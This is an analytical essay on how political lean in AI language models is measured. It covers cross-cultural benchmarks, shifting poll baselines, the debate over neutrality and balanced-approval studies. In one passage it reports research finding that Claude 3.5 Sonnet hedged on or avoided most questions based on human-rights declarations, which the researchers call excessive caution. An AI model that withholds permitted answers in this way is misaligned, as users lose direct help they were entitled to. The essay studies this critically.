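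Chen and colleagues had Gemini judge 500 answers while playing people from ten national backgrounds, to show why a common standard is hard to find. The French and Russian personas agreed with each other on fewer than 70% of the answers, as did the personas from Germany and the Arabic-speaking countries. But the prompt told Gemini to "strictly adhere" to each culture's values, so the experiment may have measured Gemini's stereotypes as much as real disagreement between cultures.

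Two native speakers of its language labelled each sample in the X-Value benchmark, and a third settled their differences. A regional consensus in X-Value is therefore largely the judgment of two or three people, following guidelines that count local laws as evidence of consensus. If they couldn't reconcile their labels, the researchers replaced the sample. This is reasonable for a benchmark that needs correct answers, but a test of political lean would lose some of its best items, because questions that native speakers can't agree on are likely to be contested.

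Language is also a poor substitute for country. X-Value's prompts pair Spanish with Spain and Portuguese with Brazil, while Arabic stands for all Arabic-speaking countries. In the Spanish samples, GPT-5.4 marked down some answers on reproductive rights for leaving out opposing views. The human annotators passed those answers because they considered the matter settled in Spain. But most Spanish speakers live elsewhere. Argentina legalised abortion in 2020, while El Salvador bans it in all cases. If written law shows consensus, the same Spanish sentence defending abortion rights is correct in Argentina and wrong in El Salvador.

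Law is an even worse guide where it punishes one side of a dispute. In Thailand, insulting the king can lead to up to 15 years in prison. Suppose a model is asked whether the monarchy should have less power. If the law is treated as proof of consensus, the model would have to defend the monarchy. If the question is treated as disputed, the answer should include critics of the monarchy but also stay within the law, and those requirements can conflict. An annotator could accept the law as a good reason for leaving the critics out, but then the government would be deciding what counts as balance.

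Chen and colleagues don't simply adopt official positions. Under their guidelines, for example, an answer praising the forced assimilation of Uyghurs should fail. But the guidelines don't distinguish a consensus people reached freely from one they can't safely question.

Polls have a similar problem, because people may hide an opinion that could get them into trouble. Researchers sometimes use a list experiment to avoid asking directly. They ask one random group how many statements on a list they agree with, and ask another the same about that list plus the sensitive statement. Nobody has to reveal which statements they chose. If the averages are 1.7 and 2.1, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive one. These estimates need large samples, and people may still be afraid to answer honestly. Where no such evidence exists, a tester should label the question "dispute restricted" and keep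 it out of the lean score, but still report how models answer it. Refusals are informative too. In Lim and Röttger's study, the Chinese models declined about 21% of requests about Chinese foreign surveillance, compared with 1.5% for the American models.

### What long-running polls show

Opinion within one country can change over time as much as it differs between countries. Gallup has asked Americans some of the same questions for decades. Its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) gives the figures on same-sex marriage and changing gender, while Pew Research Center's *U.S. public opinion about legalizing marijuana, 1969-2025* compiles Gallup's results on cannabis. The cannabis figures by party come from *Nearly Two-Thirds of Adults Favor Legalizing Marijuana, but Support Dips Among Republicans* (2025), a summary of the same poll by the campaign group NORML.

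| Question | First figure | Highest | Latest | Democrats, latest | Republicans, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should same-sex marriage be legal? | 27% (1996) | 71% (2022–23) | 65% (May 2026) | 87% | 37% |
| Should marijuana use be legal? | 12% (1969) | 70% (2023) | 64% (October 2025) | 85% | 40% |
| Is changing one's gender morally acceptable? | 46% (2021) | 46% (2021) | 38% (May 2026) | 60% | 5% |

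A question about same-sex marriage now separates Republicans from Democrats much better than it did during most of the period when national support was rising. The gap between the parties was 32 points in both 2004 and 2022, according to figures in Lotz (2026), *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks*, and it grew to 50 points by 2026. Republican support fell by 18 points between 2022 and 2026, while Democratic support was unchanged. A tester in 2022, when 55% of Republicans supported same-sex marriage, could have assumed that the question was becoming settled, or "tipping" in Hess's sense.

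Republican support for legalising cannabis has similarly fallen, from 55% in 2023 to 40% in 2025. But the explanation depends partly on the poll. Morning Consult (2025) found that support among registered voters fell from 64% to 57% between 2020 and 2025, and attributes this largely to a 10-point drop among women. The party gap also depends on the question. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked about medical and recreational use separately, 56% of conservative and moderate Democrats favoured legalising both, almost the same as the 54% of moderate and liberal Republicans.

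### An unchanged answer

If opinion moves and the test doesn't, a model's position relative to the public changes even when its answers stay the same. Suppose a model always fully supports legal cannabis and the tester counts agreement as left-wing. Its score on the item is -1 in every year. The public's score is the share against minus the share in favour, with people who have no opinion counting as zero:

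| Year | In favour | Against | Public's score | Model's score minus the public's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 12% | 84% | +0.72 | -1.72 |
| 2000 | 31% | 64% | +0.33 | -1.33 |
| 2013 | 58% | 39% | -0.19 | -0.81 |
| 2023 | 70% | 29% | -0.41 | -0.59 |
| 2025 | 64% | 33% | -0.31 | -0.69 |

An answer that was radical in 1969 was the majority view by 2013. Public opinion then moved slightly away from it between 2023 and 2025. A test that measures answers against the midpoint of its scale, as the Political Compass does, would not show these changes.

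A tester can update the reference point with each new poll, but single polls are noisy. Support for legal cannabis appeared to fall from 58% in 2013 to 51% in 2014 and return to 58% in 2015. Averaging two or three years gives a steadier reference point, although it responds more slowly to real changes.

### Linking old and new item sets

Updating the items is harder than updating the polls. If a tester replaces the whole list and a model's score changes, the tester can't tell whether the change came from the model or the new questions. Political scientists have the same problem when they track public opinion, because pollsters drop old questions and add new ones. One of them, James Stimson, developed a method for dealing with this and used it to estimate the "policy mood", or how liberal or conservative the public's policy preferences are in a given year.

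His method compares the answers to each question only with answers to the same question in other years. From 2023 to 2025, for example, Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage fell from 71% to 68%, a ratio of 0.96, and support for legal cannabis fell from 70% to 64%, a ratio of 0.91. The average ratio is about 0.94, so a liberal mood score of 60 in 2023 would become about 56 in 2025. Another question, asked only in 2025 and 2027, could extend the series. No question has to appear in every year, as long as enough of them overlap.

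Two questions are far too few for a real estimate, and Stimson used a large collection. He also gave more weight to questions whose answers moved with the shared trend. This method works best when opinions on many issues rise and fall together, as opinions on government spending often do. Support for same-sex marriage, by contrast, rose for more than two decades, so including many questions like it could make the public appear to be moving left on everything.

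Researchers compare legislatures by using people as the link between them. A politician who served in two Congresses voted on both sets of bills, which puts the bills on a common scale if the politician's views stayed roughly the same. Boris Shor and Nolan McCarty compared American state legislatures, which vote on different bills, with a questionnaire that candidates in many states had answered.

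AI testers have a better link than either of these, because an open-weight model that somebody has saved never changes its mind. A tester can give several saved models both the old list and the new one, using the same settings. Suppose three of them score -0.5, -0.2 and +0.1 on the old list and -0.45, -0.30 and -0.15 on the new one. The relationship is then:

new score = -0.2 + 0.5 x old score

A new model that scores -0.3 on the new list would have scored about -0.2 on the old one. Without this step, a reader might conclude that models had moved to the left. Real results won't fit a line so neatly, so a tester needs more than three models, including some on each side of the centre. Commercial models are less suitable because companies change and retire them.

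### When an anchor changes its meaning

Items that appear in both the old and new lists are called anchor items. They link the lists only if they keep the same meaning, which can change even when the wording doesn't. In 1996, no American state allowed same-sex couples to marry, so supporting same-sex marriage meant supporting a change. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling, it has meant supporting current law. A model that tends to favour existing law might have opposed same-sex marriage in 1996 and supported it after the ruling, without any shift in its lean on gay rights. The wording can also change. Until 2020, Gallup asked whether marijuana use "should be made legal", but it now asks whether it "should be legal", which suits a country where many states have already legalised it.

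An anchor can even move from one side of politics to the other. When the House of Representatives approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, 132 of the 175 Republicans who voted supported it, while most Democrats opposed it. Under Trump, the Republican leadership has promoted tariffs. A test that still counts support for free trade as right-wing would now rate a model as further right for holding a view that many of Trump's critics share.

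To find a faulty anchor, a tester can leave out one item at a time and see whether the link between the lists changes. An item that moves differently from all the others is worth checking. This method will miss the problem if most of the anchors have changed meaning together. Recent party labels and poll results can help show whether an item still divides people in the direction the tester assumed. But the mix of people who identify with a party also changes. Some of the fall in Republican support for same-sex marriage could come from people who favor it leaving the party, and Gallup's figures alone can't separate this from people changing their minds.

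### Training cutoffs

A model may also know nothing about events after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, unless it can search the web. A model with a 2022 cutoff could reasonably report that most Republicans supported same-sex marriage. That answer was wrong by 2026, but the error would be evidence of old information rather than a political lean.

The problem affects Lim and Röttger's study, where one of the 60 issues was Trump's outreach to China during his second presidential transition, which began in November 2024. GPT-4o-mini's training text ended in October 2023 and Llama 3.3's in December 2023. This issue had the highest refusal rate in English, about 13%, probably because some models' training text didn't cover the transition. When such a model does write about the issue, the details have to be made up or based on text about Trump's first term.

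A later cutoff doesn't completely solve the problem, because most of the training text is still older. Americans argued about same-sex marriage most intensely in the years before the 2015 ruling, so a model's training data may include far more about that debate than about the recent decline in Republican support. Nobody outside the companies can easily check how much weight each period has in training.

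A tester can separate outdated knowledge from lean by first asking factual questions about the current state of a dispute, such as what the law is and where the parties stand. The tester can then ask the opinion question twice, once alone and once after a short, dated summary of the facts. If the summary changes the answer, outdated knowledge may be part of the reason, but the choice of facts in the summary can also push the model to one side. If the model uses web search, the tester should record the date of every run, because the answers can change with the news even if the model doesn't.

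## Whether any set of questions can be neutral

Even within one country and one year, testers can reasonably define a neutral list of questions in several ways, and the same model can get a different score under each. A list will satisfy all the definitions only by luck. But a tester can choose one definition, explain the choice and check whether people on both sides accept the list as fair.

### Four ways to balance a list

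Suppose a pool has ten yes-or-no questions about policy. Most of the public takes the left-wing side on six of them and the right-wing side on the other four. A model that agrees with the majority on all ten would score as follows:

| Rule for choosing questions | Questions used | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Draw at random from the pool | Any number | -0.2 on average |
| Use equal numbers with left-wing and right-wing majorities | Four of each | 0 |
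| Weight by salience, with the right-majority questions carrying 60% of the weight | All ten | +0.2 |
| Let each side choose the same number | Three from each side | 0, if each side chooses questions on which most people agree with it |

For this model, the score is simply:

S = R - L

R is the share of total weight on questions with right-wing majorities, and L is the share on questions with left-wing majorities. The rules agree only if they assign the same R and the same L, and there is no particular reason why they should.

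Each rule has some merit. A random draw stops the tester from favouring particular questions, but it keeps any slant in the pool. Using equal numbers gives a score of zero to a model that always follows public opinion, but it requires dropping two real disputes. Weighting by salience reflects what voters care about, but a surge of concern about immigration could move the score even if the model's answers stayed the same. Letting each side choose questions seems fair, but each has a reason to nominate those on which its position is popular.

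A tester might also call a list balanced because agreement counts as left on half the statements and right on the other half. This protects against acquiescence, but it doesn't determine which topics to include. If the model in the example answers consistently, it will still score -0.2 whichever way the tester words the ten questions.

The choice of rule matters most for models with mixed views, since a model that takes the left-wing side on all ten questions scores -1 under every rule in the table.

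### Where to put zero

The tester also has to choose a reference point. Suppose every majority in the example is 60% to 40%, and the two main parties score -0.8 and +0.6 on the ten questions. With equal weights, the model's score of -0.2 then has several possible meanings:

| Reference point | Its own score | Model's lean relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the scale | 0 | -0.2 |
| Average voter | -0.04 | -0.16 |
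| Median answer to each question | -0.2 | 0 |
| Midpoint between the two parties | -0.1 | -0.1 |

"Median voter" is ambiguous here. The median answer to a yes-or-no question is the majority answer, so a model that always gives it has no lean by that measure. But if people's views on the ten questions are unrelated, the voter in the middle of the overall ranking gives five left-wing answers and five right-wing ones. The model is to the left of that voter, even though it always agrees with the majority.

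The scale midpoint needs no outside data, but it depends on how ambitious the proposals are. Almost everyone would look right-wing on a list of radical left-wing proposals. Party averages reflect real political choices, but they shift when the parties change their positions. If the right-wing party in the example moved from +0.6 to +1, the model's relative lean would change from -0.1 to -0.3. Chalmers University of Technology could describe most models as near the middle of Swedish politics partly because the Swedish parties defined that middle.

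Public opinion has a better democratic claim to be the reference point, although majorities can be wrong. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites work by Motoki and colleagues that found GPT's values to the left of the average American's. It also describes a study that compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with its answers while impersonating people from across the political spectrum. The reference point in that study was the model's own portrayal of each side, which may be a stereotype. Expert opinion has the same limits here as in deciding which questions are contested, and experts can have their own political leanings.

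Anthropic tests for equal treatment, which avoids placing anyone on a scale. The tester only compares how well the model helps two sides, but somebody still has to decide what the sides are. The remaining option is to ask people on each side whether they approve of the model's replies.

### The case that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system can approximate political neutrality but never fully achieve it. The paper defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

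Fisher and colleagues first argue that neutrality itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility. This is true, so no test can be neutral toward people who reject those values. But a lean score only needs to be neutral between left and right, and many people on both sides accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues concede something similar near the end of their paper, where they say that neutrality of justification, which means not basing political principles on the superiority of one idea of the good life, may be possible for those who accept that it rests on specific values.

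They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral position, because moderate views are political positions too. This is a good objection to treating the midpoint of a scale as neutral, but it is less convincing against a model that describes a dispute without taking a position. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, also says that moderate views are positions, but he concludes that neutral writing should take no position and should present each main view sympathetically, with its best arguments. A writer still has to decide which views are the main ones and how much space each deserves.

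Fisher and colleagues reply that taking no position favours the stronger side. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports a related worry from Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, that neutral models could reinforce the status quo. This is an argument about effects. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A tester can accept this and still choose questions by a procedure that treats both sides alike, even if the published result helps one of them.

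Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because outcomes are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But researchers can measure some outcomes. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes an experiment from early 2024 in which talking about politics with chatbots moved people's voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. Such a shift is harder to interpret than to measure, since good arguments ought to change some minds. Stray points out that a model trained never to change anyone's vote would have to hide relevant facts or even lie.

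A model is unlikely to be perfectly neutral, because training data and human feedback contain biases, and even a model that is neutral on average can give a slanted reply. But developers can correct for some biases, and a tester usually only needs to know whether the remaining lean is large enough to matter.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues don't think developers should give up. They quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to approximate it:

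- **In a single reply,** a model can refuse, give related information without answering, present all reasonable views, or label its own bias.
- **Across a whole system,** a developer can treat all users alike, mirror each user's politics, or disclose the system's leanings.
- **Across the market,** users can choose among models with different leanings.

Some kinds of neutrality conflict. For example, a model can't mirror each user's politics and also give every user the same answer. A tester therefore has to know which kind a developer is aiming for before deciding whether the model falls short.

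The researchers also had to decide which questions needed a neutral answer before they could test any models. They wanted direct answers to 48 questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints on 69% of them and avoided answering another 17%. The researchers treat this as excessive caution, but that finding depends on their view that these questions are settled, and they describe the answers they wanted as subjective.

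Stray's definition is the best reply to the claim that neutrality is impossible, because it doesn't require a viewpoint outside politics. He starts from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which treats fairness as an empirical question of whether editors can write an article that all the major participants in a dispute agree presents their views accurately. On this approach, a text is neutral between particular groups if people in each group say it represents them fairly. A tester could apply the same standard to a list of questions.

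This lets researchers measure neutrality, but doesn't make it universal. A list that Democrats and Republicans both accept may still leave out what libertarians or socialists care about most. Stray acknowledges that somebody has to decide which positions are significant enough to include.

### Asking users to judge slant

Hall and two other political scientists, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, had the public judge how slanted replies were. In their study, cited earlier for finding that most models seemed left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions, 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations. They compared replies from the 24 models in pairs without knowing which model had written each one.

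When the researchers pooled each company's models, they found that people perceived four times as much left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Republicans perceived more slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, so the result is hard to dismiss as conservative suspicion of AI.

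Instructing a model to be neutral reduced perceived slant. In a later account of the research, *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted replies higher in quality. He also reports that AI models' judgements of slant often differed from people's, which is a problem for the many tests that use an AI grader.

Hall himself says that perceived slant isn't the same as inaccuracy. A correct statement can seem biased to someone who disagrees with it. The researchers tried to limit this problem by choosing questions whose answers depend on values, such as whether to abolish the death penalty.

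Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports how the public judged models' replies on what it describes as 30 of the most salient issues in American politics. The public also had a small part in choosing the questions, because the researchers asked respondents what else they would ask the models and added some of their suggestions. The researchers chose most of the questions themselves and decided which suggestions to use.

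### Approval from both sides

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested a version of Stray's definition on a large scale. They call a reply neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from opposing groups while keeping their approval equal. In symbols, the neutral reply is:

y* = the reply in P with the smallest |s_1 - s_2|

Here s_1 and s_2 are the two groups' approval scores. P, the Pareto frontier, contains every reply that can't be improved for one group without making it worse for the other. The frontier matters because two groups can give a reply equally low scores.

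The study covered 20 American policy issues. For each one, the researchers took ten prompts from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They edited the posts lightly and had to write one neutral prompt on school vouchers themselves. Five models answered all 200 prompts in their default style. For each prompt, GPT-5.4 also wrote one reply for each side and a balanced reply that gave both sides a paragraph of equal length.

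The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one reply on each. They answered seven questions about every reply, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The scores below show how much people approved of the replies, where 0 means "strongly disagree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response", 0.5 is neutral and 1 means "strongly agree":

| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
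|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced reply came closest to the researchers' ideal on 60% of the issues, compared with 15% for the next best. Each side's approval of it was only about 0.06 points lower than for a reply written entirely from that side's point of view. Grok's default replies were just as even between the two sides, but both sides liked them less, so Grok reached the frontier on only one issue in 20.

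On every issue, at least one kind of reply scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, but 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", which counts as 0.75. People were less willing to accept balance on some subjects. When the reply included both sides, conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. One participant complained that school vouchers don't have two sides.

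The study supports the usual finding of a left lean, since four of the five default models did better with liberals. It also shows that a model can appeal to liberals on some issues and conservatives on others. Most of the default replies did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. The participants were mostly women and younger than the general public. All the replies were short, and longer conversations might produce different results.

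### The same list behind several studies

Stray and colleagues chose their 20 issues by hand, guided by national surveys of the problems Americans consider most important and by the topics in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. The Washington Post test also used questions from that study. The three projects used different models and ways of scoring, so they are useful checks on each other's methods, but they are much weaker checks on the choice of topics because all three drew on the same list.

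The wording of each issue also determined which side people were counted on. For guns, Stray and colleagues compared three common survey questions and preferred one that pollsters had asked in 39 surveys, about whether it is more important to protect gun rights or control gun ownership. Their final version asks whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. Someone who wants both tighter background checks and a strong right to own a gun has to choose one side.

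A tester would need to change the list before using it to measure lean directly. The researchers label the "for" position liberal on 13 of the 20 issues, so a model that tends to agree with statements could falsely appear to lean left. This matters less in their study because participants rated replies to prompts from both sides.

### Who should write the questions

Political opponents could draft the questions together. Partisans from each side would propose the same number of topics, then revise the wording until both sides accepted it. Each side should be able to veto wording but not topics. In the ten-question example, if each side could veto every topic on which it was unpopular, no questions would remain.

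People from opposing parties who draft the questions together would probably catch loaded terms and unfair descriptions that a politically similar team would miss. But partisans may be more extreme than ordinary voters, and two parties can agree to leave out a subject that embarrasses both. A tester can check the questions by asking larger groups on each side whether every question describes their position fairly.

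A panel of ordinary citizens is less likely to protect party interests, but a small random panel can be lopsided. If a country is evenly divided and a tester picks 25 people at random, there is about a 42% chance that at least 15 will come from the same side. Quotas for each side prevent this, but the tester then has to decide which sides get a quota.

Stray and colleagues suggest using data to choose positions and issues. A clustering method can choose k positions to represent n people so that any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people gets fair representation. With 1,000 people and four positions, a group of 250 would be large enough. They also suggest finding divisive issues from patterns in surveys or legislators' votes. These methods leave less to the tester's judgement, but they can only find issues that pollsters or legislators have already raised. Letting citizens submit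 their own statements, as they also suggest, would widen the range of issues.

The tester should publish the question pool and the selection rule before running any models, no matter who writes the questions. Publishing the rule doesn't show that it is the right one, so the tester should also report the score under other reasonable rules. If those scores are -0.2, 0 and +0.2, as in the example, the tester has no good basis for saying that the model leans left.

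Another remedy is to publish results by issue instead of as a single score. Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" that would, for example, report economic and social views separately, with different labels for different countries. A single score can hide differences between issues. The average gap between conservatives' and liberals' approval of Grok's replies was only 0.01, but liberals preferred its replies on abortion and universal basic income, while conservatives preferred them on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

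Results for individual issues need larger samples. In the balanced-approval study, each kind of reply received only about 186 approval ratings per issue. If half came from each side and the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, a gap of less than about 0.09 between the sides could easily be due to chance.

Leaving out the overall score also doesn't make the list of questions neutral, because readers will notice which issues appear and may average the results themselves. But if the tester publishes every answer, readers can at least choose their own weights for the questions and check whether the model still shows the same lean.
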